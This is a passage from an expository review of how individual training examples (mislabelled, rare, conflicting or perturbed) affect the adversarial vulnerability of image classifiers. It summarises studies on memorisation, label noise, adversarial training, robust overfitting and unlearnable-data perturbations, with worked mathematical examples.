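One problem is that the label changes along with the input. In a two-class model with a single output $f(x)$, the loss gradients for "panda" and "gibbon" are both multiples of $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, with opposite signs. Changing only the label in the formula from "panda" to "gibbon", while keeping the same photograph, therefore swaps the helpful and harmful training examples. Some of the apparent change in support under attack could come from this swap. A fairer comparison would keep the correct label in the formula both times, or compute influence on clean images with wrong labels as a control.

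Ordinary errors can come from identifiable training examples. Koh and Liang deliberately created such a case with hospital records, so they knew the cause in advance. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a training set of about 20,000 patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after discharge. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, and the three who had returned pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

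A researcher could test the claim for adversarial examples by attacking a set of images, finding the training examples that most oppose the correct label at each attacked image, and retraining without them from the same starting weights and with the same data order. If those examples caused the error, the retrained model should classify the attacked image correctly more often than a model retrained without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. The researcher could also compare it with models retrained without random examples of the wrong class, or without the attacked image's nearest neighbours from that class. These controls matter because almost any retraining can make a finely tuned attack fail, as the split-MNIST experiment suggests for the smallest perturbations.

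The researcher would also need to attack the retrained model afresh, because removing training points can correct the saved adversarial example while leaving the model nearly as fragile as before. In the example with 100 perpendicular points, the attack of length 10 on the linear model brings the score at point $j$ down to zero. If we remove ten of the other 99 points and retrain, the score for the saved attacked input rises to $0.99-0.89=0.10$, so the label is correct again. But a new attack needs a length of only $100/\sqrt{90}$, or about 10.5, to bring the score back to zero.

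In that example, the 99 opposing points together cause the whole error, but removing the "top" ten would have no more effect than removing any other ten. The experiment could therefore confirm that a few identifiable examples are responsible, but a negative result would not rule out opposition spread across the training set. To test for that, the researcher would have to remove increasingly large groups and see whether fresh attacks need longer perturbations, while checking that accuracy on clean images does not fall.

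Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Dhaliwal and Shintre removed examples and retrained the model. A version that needs less compute would start from the finished model and take a few training steps that reduce the weight of the opposing examples, much as *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* corrected mistaken predictions. It would test whether those examples keep the existing model giving the wrong answer, but not whether the model would have been vulnerable without them.

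## Mislabelled, rare and conflicting training examples

To find the training examples behind adversarial errors, one could start with those that fit badly with the rest of the data. An image may have the wrong label, be so unusual that no other training image helps the model classify it, or share a prominent feature with images of another class. A network can usually fit such images, but doing so might create weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

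### Measuring memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorisation scores, the gain in accuracy on an example from training on it, for three standard image datasets. For a training method $A$ and a training set $S$, the score of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is a trained model, $S\setminus i$ is the training set without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the random choices made in training. A typical panda image scores near 0, while a panda image mislabelled "gibbon" scores near 1 if the network fits the label, because the network would not learn to give it that label from the other examples.

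Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 training images. Any one image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from the other 1,200. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on that image gives its score, so the same 4,000 networks provide scores for every image. Retraining without each image in turn, often enough to get the error in each score below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. The scores describe training on 70% of the data, when the network has fewer similar images to help it classify each one.

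On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images scored above 0.25. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples. Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where including the training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs. Removing the 964 training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy by 2.46 points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

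For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large. Some correct predictions therefore depend heavily on a single example, unlike predictions in the models where many examples each contribute a little. An attack on such an image might succeed by cancelling that one example's effect on the prediction, but Feldman and Zhang did not study attacks.

Retraining only the last layer of a trained network, with the earlier layers fixed, produced just 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers, so experiments that retrain only the top of a network, such as Koh and Liang's with dogs and fish, would miss most of it.

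### How few wrong labels an attacker needs

A network can memorise many wrong labels and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) explains this by distinguishing the labels a model stores from those it expresses at new inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores wrong labels and also expresses them, since it copies a wrong label to any new input closest to the mislabelled example. Another classifier might return the stored label only at the exact training input and take a majority vote among similar examples everywhere else. It stores just as many wrong labels but hardly ever expresses them on ordinary inputs.

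An attacker, however, can search for the places where a stored error shows. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that under certain conditions every classifier that fits the wrong labels is vulnerable. Suppose that $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together hold at least a share $c_1$ of the data. Each ball holds at least a share $c_2/k$, and all the points in a ball truly belong to one class. Each training label is flipped with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples is

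$$m\ \ge\ \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$ can change the classifier's answer to a wrong one on at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs.

The proof uses a union bound over the $k$ balls. A random training example falls in a given ball and has a flipped label with probability at least $c_2\eta/k$. The chance that none of the $m$ examples does so is at most $e^{-c_2\eta m/k}$, which the condition on $m$ keeps below $\delta/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ balls lacks a wrong label is therefore at most $\delta$. If a ball contains a mislabelled training point, the attacker can move any input in the ball onto that point, because two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart. The classifier gives the wrong answer there because it has fitted the wrong label.

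This takes few wrong labels. If the data are spread evenly over 100 balls and $W$ wrong labels fall at random, a given ball contains none of them with probability $0.99^W$. The attacker can therefore expect to succeed on a fraction $1-0.99^W$ of inputs.

| Wrong labels | Share of a training set of 60,000 | Inputs open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.12% | 50% |
| 230 | 0.38% | 90% |
| 460 | 0.77% | 99% |

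Adding correctly labelled examples does not help, because only the number of wrong labels matters. Someone who could choose which labels to flip would need to flip only 100, one in each ball.

The calculation assumes that the model fits every wrong label exactly and that the attacker's budget is large enough to cross a whole ball. The second assumption fails for photographs at the usual budgets. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, two images in the same ball could differ by at most 8/255 at any pixel, so a ball would contain little more than near copies of one picture.

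### Experiments with flipped labels

Sanyal and colleagues made a simple dataset with tightly clustered classes by adding random noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1. They generated 4,000 training examples this way and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a four-layer network on these examples and attacked it with projected gradient descent, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 64/255.

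When the added noise was weak, the examples of each class were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it made few errors with or without an attack. With stronger noise, the network could memorise each image's label from the image's random details. For some rates of label flipping, the error on clean test images then stayed close to zero while the error under attack rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, random labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the error on clean test images.

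In the simple dataset, Sanyal and colleagues also compared the network's internal representations of training images and attacked images. Most of the attacked 0s lay close to training 0s mislabelled as 1s, and the same held with the classes reversed. Some closeness is expected, because the network gives both groups the same wrong label. Still, this is among the most direct evidence that attacks move inputs towards particular training examples. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training steps, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones.

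### Why the theorem does not explain real networks

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions that the data form dense balls and that each ball contains one class. Their bound applies to any bounded region $\mathcal C$ that holds a share $\mu(\mathcal C)$ of the data. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover the region. If

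$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal C)\,\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits the training labels is open to attack with budget $\rho$ on at least a share $\mu(\mathcal C)/4$ of inputs.

The number of training examples the theorem requires, $N$, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.2 and the whole range of possible images as the region, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it requires about $10^{784}$ examples, yet experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. The gap remains even though real images occupy only a small part of that range, because the data would need to have fewer than two dimensions for the theorem to match the results for CIFAR-10.

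A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions. For points spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal showed that a classifier can fit $1.01^d$ examples, wrong labels included, and still resist nearly all attacks smaller than a quarter of the sphere's radius. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion examples. Random points on such a sphere are so far apart that the classifier can confine its wrong answers to tiny regions around the mislabelled examples, and hardly any other inputs come near those regions.

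High dimension alone therefore does not put many correct inputs close to a wrong label. The region of wrong answers must also extend well beyond the mislabelled example, which depends on the kind of model and how it is trained. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie along a line in a plane. One classifier gives the wrong answer only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. Another gives it in a T-shaped region, whose stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide bar runs just above the line. Both classify nearly all ordinary inputs correctly, but with the second, an attacker can push any input beneath the bar slightly upwards into the wrong region. A handful of wrong labels can then make a large share of the data vulnerable to attack. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer behave similarly, so that the number of examples needed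 grows only polynomially with the dimension.

### Wrong labels in a linear model

A linear model can also spread the effect of wrong labels. Suppose that each of 10,000 training examples has a shared coordinate, equal to 10 for one class and −10 for the other. Each example also has a private coordinate, equal to 100 for that example and 0 for all others. Gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero, finds the smallest weights that fit all the labels. If the labels are correct, the model relies almost entirely on the shared coordinate, and an attacker needs a change of length 9.95 to flip the model's prediction on a new input, compared with 10 to change the input's true class.

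Now flip a share $\eta$ of the labels. The weight on the shared coordinate becomes

$$w_0=\frac{10{,}000\times10\,(1-2\eta)}{100^2+10{,}000\times10^2}\approx0.099\,(1-2\eta).$$

The shared coordinate contradicts the label of a mislabelled example, so the model must fit that label through the example's private coordinate. If support for the true class counts as positive, the weight on a private coordinate is $(1-10w_0)/100$ for a correctly labelled example and $-(1+10w_0)/100$ for a mislabelled one. If 1% of the labels are wrong, these weights are about 0.0003 and −0.0197.

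The model still classifies every new input correctly, because its weights are zero on the new inputs' private coordinates. But an attacker can now flip the answer by adding a little of each mislabelled example to the input, and a total change of length 4.4 is enough. Nearly four-fifths of the squared length of that change lies along the private coordinates of the 100 mislabelled examples. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a change of length 1.3 is enough.

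Here the opposing contributions come mainly from identifiable training examples. Flipping labels among the 100 perpendicular points would only reverse some signs in the sum and leave the attack's length at 10. Wrong labels do harm when they contradict a pattern the other examples share, because the model can then fit them only by putting large weights on accidental details.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that when the smallest-weight linear fit to noisy data overfits benignly, it is always vulnerable to attack, even if the true function is robust. Penalising large weights does not fully solve this, because under suitable conditions no penalty strength keeps both the ordinary error and the error under attack small.

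Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extended the analysis to every method that fits the training data closely, where the task is to predict a number. If $\xi_i$ is the error in the label of example $i$ and the model fits every label to within $\delta$, then the attack adds an error of at least the order of

$$\int \mathbb E\max_{i\ \text{within reach of}\ x}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

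where the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The attacker moves the input to the training point with the largest label error within reach. More data can make this worse, because it puts more such points within reach, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. A model that fits the labels loosely enough avoids the penalty. Their analysis keeps the number of dimensions fixed while the training set grows, so the points eventually crowd together, unlike the widely separated points on Paleka and Sanyal's sphere.

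How a classifier fits wrong labels can matter more than whether it fits them. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy data and still be nearly as accurate as possible on clean inputs and under moderate attacks.

### Real labelling mistakes

People do not mislabel images at random. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on human-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which about 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong, and trained others with the same shares of random label errors. The random errors reduced robustness more on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

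Ordinary labelling mistakes probably explain little of the vulnerability of standard CIFAR-10 networks, because people tend to mislabel unusual images. The CIFAR-10 images that annotators got wrong had higher memorisation scores than average, which suggests that they resemble few others in the data. A wrong label on such an image makes few other inputs vulnerable. Random errors affect more inputs because they also fall on typical images, which many inputs resemble.

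### Groups of examples that push in opposite directions

Correctly labelled examples can also conflict. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023), Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at every step, and recorded the loss on each image. They picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most, then sorted them into groups by eye.

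The groups came in pairs that shared a strong feature but had different labels. One pair was planes and other things, all against a bright sky. Another was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. Training on either group in a pair lowered the loss on that group and raised the loss on the other by a similar amount. Images in the two groups are very similar under the network's kernel, but their labels push the network's output in opposite directions.

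A model with one weight shows how this can make training unstable. Let the sky feature have size $a$, and let the output be $ua$, where $u$ is the weight. Half the images are planes, with target 1, and half are not, with target −1. The gradients of the two groups' squared losses are

$$a(ua-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a(ua+1).$$

At $u=0$ these are $-a$ and $a$, so they cancel however large $a$ is. Away from zero, each gradient descent step on the average loss multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta a^2$, where $\eta$ is now the step size. With $\eta=0.01$ and $a=14$, the factor is −0.96, so $u$ changes sign at every step while shrinking towards zero. With $a=15$, the factor is −1.25, so $u$ still changes sign at every step but moves further from zero.

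Rosenfeld and Risteski observed something similar in the real network. Early in training, it learned to associate sky with planes, the quickest way to reduce the loss on such images. As it became more sensitive to the feature, each step overshot, and the losses on the two groups rose and fell in turn until the overall loss spiked. When they gave the network a plain sky-coloured square, its output alternated between "plane" and other classes. Its response to the colour grew rapidly, then slowly declined as it learned to use other features. They found similar patterns in other image networks, in a language model and in training with random batches. They did not define the groups formally, and identifying them required some judgement.

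This is good evidence that training examples push a network strongly in opposing directions during training and that the network can settle into a balance between them, but not that attacks upset this balance. Rosenfeld and Risteski connect the groups to several puzzles about how networks train, but not to adversarial examples, and no later study appears to have made that link. The connection can't be assumed, because in the model with one weight, $u$ is zero when the two groups balance exactly. The output then does not depend on the sky, so an attacker would gain nothing by changing it. To find out whether real networks differ, researchers could remove one group of a pair, retrain, and test whether new attacks rely more or less on the shared feature.

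### What rare examples are good for

Even if unusual training examples help attackers, removing them as a defence can reduce accuracy on similar test images, as Feldman and Zhang's results show. More recent work has found a further benefit of memorising these examples.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied whether a model can combine things it has seen only once. They trained networks to add the labels of three pictures. Most were MNIST digits, but ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each of these characters had a label from 0 to 9 and appeared in only one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

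One network processed each of three pictures separately and added the results. Its test loss was 0.18 when it memorised the training set and 2.87 when a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, although its training loss with the penalty was only 0.02. Another network, which mixed the three pictures from the first layer, had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so memorisation helped only when the architecture could combine what it had memorised.

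Zhou and colleagues proved that training a linear model can recover the right weight for most features that appear only once, to within about the size of the label noise. This is useful when the label is right, but a wrong label teaches the model a wrong weight that nothing corrects, as with the private coordinates of the mislabelled examples. They acknowledge that memorising mislabelled rare features can do harm, but they did not test their networks under attack.

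### Removing outliers from the training set

In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) tested whether removing outliers makes a network more robust. They identified outliers in two ways. For MNIST, they trained a network on digits from 340 computer fonts and discarded the handwritten digits it did not confidently recognise. They also trained networks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and discarded the training images that each network classified with low confidence.

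Networks trained on the remaining images were harder to attack. The strictest threshold based on fonts kept 30,618 of the 60,000 MNIST images, and accuracy after five steps of an iterative gradient attack was 82.8%. The strictest threshold based on the network's own confidence kept 24,678 images, and accuracy after the same attack was above 92.6%. On both MNIST and SVHN, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to the images as the threshold rose. But discarding 30% of the SVHN images lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.26% to 89.41%.

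The experiment does not show that the outliers caused the original weakness, because Liu and colleagues did not compare their networks with others trained on equally small random samples, and removing half of a dataset could change robustness in other ways. Their five-step attack is also weak by current standards.

They then used the two kinds of network to detect adversarial examples, flagging an input if networks trained with and without the outliers gave very different outputs. This caught 99.26% of the standard Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 94.67% on SVHN. However, they had made the MNIST examples to fool the network trained without outliers. Such examples often fail against a retrained network, so removing random images instead of outliers might have produced a similar difference. They left for future work the question of whether an attacker who knew about the detector could evade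 it.

A more basic problem with removing images by confidence is that it can discard unusual but valid examples along with mislabelled ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and distinguishes between rare classes, unusual but valid examples of a class, and noise such as wrong labels. A lobster against a cluttered background is a valid example that the model should learn, and a crab labelled "lobster" is an error, but the model may find both hard to fit.

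According to the survey, Xu and colleagues found that memorising harmless unusual examples improved accuracy on clean images but had little effect on robustness, while memorising harmful ones lowered accuracy on typical images. This suggests that removing all unusual examples would lower clean accuracy for little gain. The survey also reports that when Carlini and colleagues removed the training examples most exposed to privacy attacks, others that had been safe became exposed. If the same happens with adversarial attacks, removing one layer of outliers could leave the network relying on the next.

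### Clean and balanced data

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even if its training set is perfectly labelled and has no rare examples. In Li, Pan and colleagues' experiments on feature averaging, the clusters were correctly labelled and roughly balanced, but the networks trained on two-class labels were still easy to attack.

In an even simpler example from Sanyal and colleagues, the data lie in small discs along two neighbouring diagonals of a grid, with one class on each diagonal. A straight line separates the classes perfectly, but it has to pass close to the edges of the discs. A staircase-shaped boundary stays farther from the discs, so it resists larger perturbations. The theorem guarantees only that at least 0.05% of inputs are open to attack with a straight boundary, but this weakness remains even with unlimited correctly labelled examples.

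They also trained two ResNet-50s on unchanged images from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. One network learned to predict the group directly. The other learned to predict the specific class, and they then added up its scores within each group. The network trained on specific classes made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation budget they tried. Both networks learned from the same images, including any unusual ones, so the difference came from how the labels grouped the images.

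## Perturbing the training data itself

Grouping the same images under different labels can change how robust a network becomes, and so can altering the images slightly before the network trains on them. If training image $i$ carries a perturbation $\delta_{i,t}$ at step $t$, its contribution at a clean image $x$ is roughly

$$c_i(x)\approx-\eta\sum_t l'_{i,t}\,K_t(x,\;x_i+\delta_{i,t}).$$

Developers perturb training images in adversarial training, and image owners do it to make unlearnable examples. The perturbation can reduce what a model learns from an image in two ways. It can make the image so easy to fit that the loss derivative $l'_{i,t}$ soon drops to almost zero, or it can alter the kernel so that training on the image no longer raises the right score on similar clean images.

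### The adversarial training objective

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation of each image within the budget $\epsilon$, and the outer minimisation finds weights that do well on the perturbed images. In practice, the developer approximates the worst perturbation for the current weights with a few steps of projected gradient descent, often ten. The developer then takes one training step on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and makes new perturbations for the next step. As in Li and Li's theory, once the network relies on a feature that the attack can erase, that feature stops helping.

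### How a small shift can hide a feature

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) showed how sensitive a network's choice of features is to the exact position of its training examples. The experiment used 10,000 generated points in 100 dimensions, where either of two coordinates was enough to tell the classes apart. The first coordinate had one value for each class, and these values were close together. The classes alternated along the second coordinate at intervals of 10, so a network using it needed a more complicated boundary but could keep that boundary far from every point. The other 98 coordinates were noise with a standard deviation of 1.

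When the first feature's size was below 0.2, the network almost ignored it and used the second. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the first, although its decision boundary then ran very close to the points. Different random starts gave the same result. An attack that shrank the first feature from 0.6 to 0.1 would move each point by at most half a unit, less than the typical noise in a single coordinate. A network trained on the moved points would use the second feature and be much harder to fool.

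Real images gave similar results. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a network on what was left. The network did not respond to fine detail, yet lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original test images. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the smoothed ones correctly, so it had relied heavily on detail it could have done without. A few more epochs of training on smoothed images removed that reliance. Networks evidently keep a boundary along a feature only while the training data support it.

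It is hard to predict which features a perturbation will hide. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nearly all the perturbations' energy was in broad patterns, but the network's resistance to changes in fine detail increased the most. As with the synthetic points, moving the examples in one direction changed how the network used another.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy, replaced just 100 of its training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels, and trained it a little more. Its accuracy stayed at 90%, but the boundary moved far away from the 100 images in the directions of the original attacks. It moved much less around 1,000 images they had not changed. This is direct evidence that particular training examples shape the boundary near them. It also suggests why adversarial training perturbs the whole training set, since protecting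 a few images did little for the rest.

### Hard examples

Some images have no features strong enough to survive an attack. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a network can fit such images in adversarial training only by memorising them.

The analysis starts from a linear classifier with the logistic loss. A correctly classified example at distance $d$ from the boundary pushes on the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^{d})$. An attack of length $\epsilon$ moves the example towards the boundary and raises this value to $1/(1+e^{d-\epsilon})$. With $\epsilon=1$, the value for an easy example at distance 5 rises from 0.007 to 0.018, while the value for a hard one at distance 0.5 rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The easy example's push grows more in proportion but stays tiny. Adversarial training therefore widens the gap between the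 two pushes, and the network spends more of its training on the hard example.

Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. They trained some networks on only the 10,000 easiest images and others on only the 10,000 hardest.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, accuracy under attack |
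|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

In ordinary training, the network learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, but in adversarial training it learned very little from the hard images, and its accuracy under attack was below the 10% expected from guessing. Small perturbations apparently erase the content that makes hard images useful.

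When Lee and colleagues included the 5,000 hardest images in adversarial training, the network could reach 100% accuracy on them under attack, but its accuracy on them was 0% when it trained without them. Part of this difference arose because they had chosen images that networks often misclassified. But when they gave those images random labels, accuracy under attack on the test set hardly changed. If the network had been learning general robust features from the images, random labels should have lowered that accuracy more.

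Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised accuracy under attack from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered accuracy under attack to 49.71%. Removing hard images helped most when they made up about 20% of the training set, and the best threshold varied with the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues therefore propose keeping all the images but training towards less confident labels on the harder ones. Their theorem that hard examples reduce robustness is weaker evidence than these experiments, because it assumes that such examples contain only fragile features and details to memorise.

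### Memorising random labels under attack

Whether a network can memorise a training set while an attacker perturbs every image depends on the training method. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, so the network could learn nothing that would generalise. Standard adversarial training failed to converge on these labels, but a variant called TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and under attack.

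For each image, TRADES minimises

$$L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i+\delta_i)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack. The first term let the network memorise the clean images, which it began to do in the first 25 epochs, while its accuracy under attack was still low. The second term then extended each memorised label to the images nearby. Standard adversarial training has no clean term, and its gradients changed abruptly after even small changes to the weights. When Dong and colleagues began with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial one, the standard method converged too. The network therefore had enough capacity all along, and the original failure came from unstable training.

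### Atypical examples and Benign Adversarial Training

Feldman and Zhang showed that memorising unusual images can help in ordinary training, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* that it helps much less under attack. They called a CIFAR-100 training image atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, which covers about 40% of the training set. During adversarial training, clean accuracy on atypical test images rose to about 40%, but accuracy on the same images under attack stayed near 10%, even as the network fitted almost all of the attacked training images.

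Atypical images also harmed accuracy on typical ones. A ResNet-18 trained adversarially without atypical images classified 92% of typical test images correctly, and 52% under attack. Adding all the atypical images lowered these figures to 85% and 44%. Atypical images did not cause this harm in ordinary training.

Xu and colleagues suspect that atypical images can mislead a network when they resemble another class. One CIFAR-100 image of a plate looks much like an apple, and a network that learns to label it a plate may become more likely to label real apples as plates too. This would be a clear case of a training example making the right answer less likely, but they did not test it by removing individual images like this one and retraining.

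Their remedy, Benign Adversarial Training, gives such images less weight. If an image has a high memorisation score and the network currently misclassifies it under attack, its loss gets the weight

$$w_i=e^{-\alpha q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class. With $\alpha=2$, an image that the network assigns to a wrong class with 80% confidence keeps only a fifth of its weight. A second term in the loss keeps the internal representations of typical images from different classes apart.

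At its most robust point in training, standard adversarial training classified 56.9% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly without an attack and 27.4% under attack. Benign Adversarial Training with $\alpha=1$ scored 59.5% and 27.3% respectively. It improved clean accuracy but not robustness, and its accuracy on atypical images under attack was still only 8.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network needs far more examples to recognise a kind of image robustly than to recognise it at all, and an atypical image has few others like it.

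### Robust overfitting

If adversarial training runs for long enough, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this *robust overfitting* in 2020. When Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a model on CIFAR-10, its test accuracy under a ten-step attack peaked at 52.64% and fell to 44.92% by the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose slightly.

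Dong and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, even for an attacked image close to the boundary, where a less confident answer would be more appropriate. Largely the same training images had a high loss under attack in two networks with different random starts, so the difficulty seems to come from the images themselves. Dong and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a running average of the network's earlier predictions, which makes the network less likely to become fully confident about hard images. Accuracy under attack then peaked at 55.79% and ended at 54.83%.

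The timing in Lee and colleagues' experiments also points to hard examples. Test accuracy under attack began to fall at epoch 100, just as the network began to fit the hard training images. Its accuracy on the easy ones hardly changed.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network also loses useful features that classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals. But they also raise the truck score on a picture of a car, which adds to the loss when the label assigns a probability of 1 to "car". Late in training, when the loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

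To measure this, Wei and colleagues split each class score into contributions from the features in the network's last layer. They averaged these contributions over attacked test images of the class, compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, and added up the positive values. At the most robust point in training, the total was 25.6 and accuracy under attack was 47.8%. By the end of training, the total had fallen to 9.0 and accuracy to 42.5%. Since ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, the average similarity dropped from about 0.28 to 0.10. The similarity hardly changed when perturbations were limited to 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, or when the network learned from another network's less confident predictions, a method that largely prevents robust overfitting.

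They support the idea with a linear model of three classes. Each class has a feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, and every feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when present. Suppose the model gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to shared ones. A feature shared with a rival cancels when the model compares the two scores, so the right class beats each rival by means of its own feature and the one it shares with the third class. The attacker targets the closer rival, which leaves only the weaker of the two shared features to count. Its mean is $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so the average lead under attack is

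$$w_1(\mu-2\epsilon)+w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\epsilon\Big).$$

Training makes $w_2$ zero once $\epsilon$ exceeds half of $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this happens at $\epsilon \approx 0.36$, while the classes' own features remain useful up to $\epsilon = 0.5$.

Wei and colleagues also prove that shared features make the right class more likely to beat a rival under attack, but the proof covers only one rival at a time. With both rivals and $\epsilon=0.45$, giving shared features the same weight as the others would lower accuracy under attack in this example from about 58% to 45%. The model therefore explains why training might drop shared features, but not why dropping them would be harmful. The evidence of harm is a correlation between the measured falls in similarity and accuracy. The network also memorises hard examples in the same period, so either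 change could be responsible for the lost robustness.

### Three ways to make data unlearnable

People who publish photographs may want to stop strangers from training networks on them. They can add a perturbation to each picture, usually within 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, chosen so that any network trained on the pictures does badly on clean images. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to keep models from learning or retaining data, describes several ways to construct these perturbations, three of which are central here.

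*Error-minimising* noise makes the images as easy as possible to fit. The owner trains a stand-in network and adjusts the noise to help it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Once a network has learned to make predictions from the noise, its loss and gradients are close to zero, so it learns almost nothing more from the real content.

A linear model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the real content gives each image a class signal of 0.5, and the noise adds another of 1.74, the $\ell_2$ length of a full 8/255 perturbation on a CIFAR-10 image. Gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero weights, gives the content a weight of 0.15, compared with 2 when there is no noise. The score on a clean test image falls from 1 to 0.08. With no other variation between images, the model still classifies the image correctly, but very little variation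 would be enough to change the classification.

*Shortcut* patterns have the same effect without a stand-in network. The owner picks a simple pattern for each class, such as a single altered pixel or a particular blur, and applies it to every image of that class. Networks learn the pattern first because it is simple and always matches the label.

*Error-maximising* noise is closer to an ordinary attack:

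$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

In one version, Targeted Adversarial Poisoning, the owner perturbs each image until an already trained network assigns it to a chosen wrong class. The gradients for the content are still large, but some point the wrong way. Suppose a clean image has one strong feature of size 1 and a group of weak features that add up to 2, and the perturbation changes that sum to −2. Training on the perturbed image gives weights of 0.2 and −0.4. A clean image of the same class then scores $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so the model assigns it to the wrong class.

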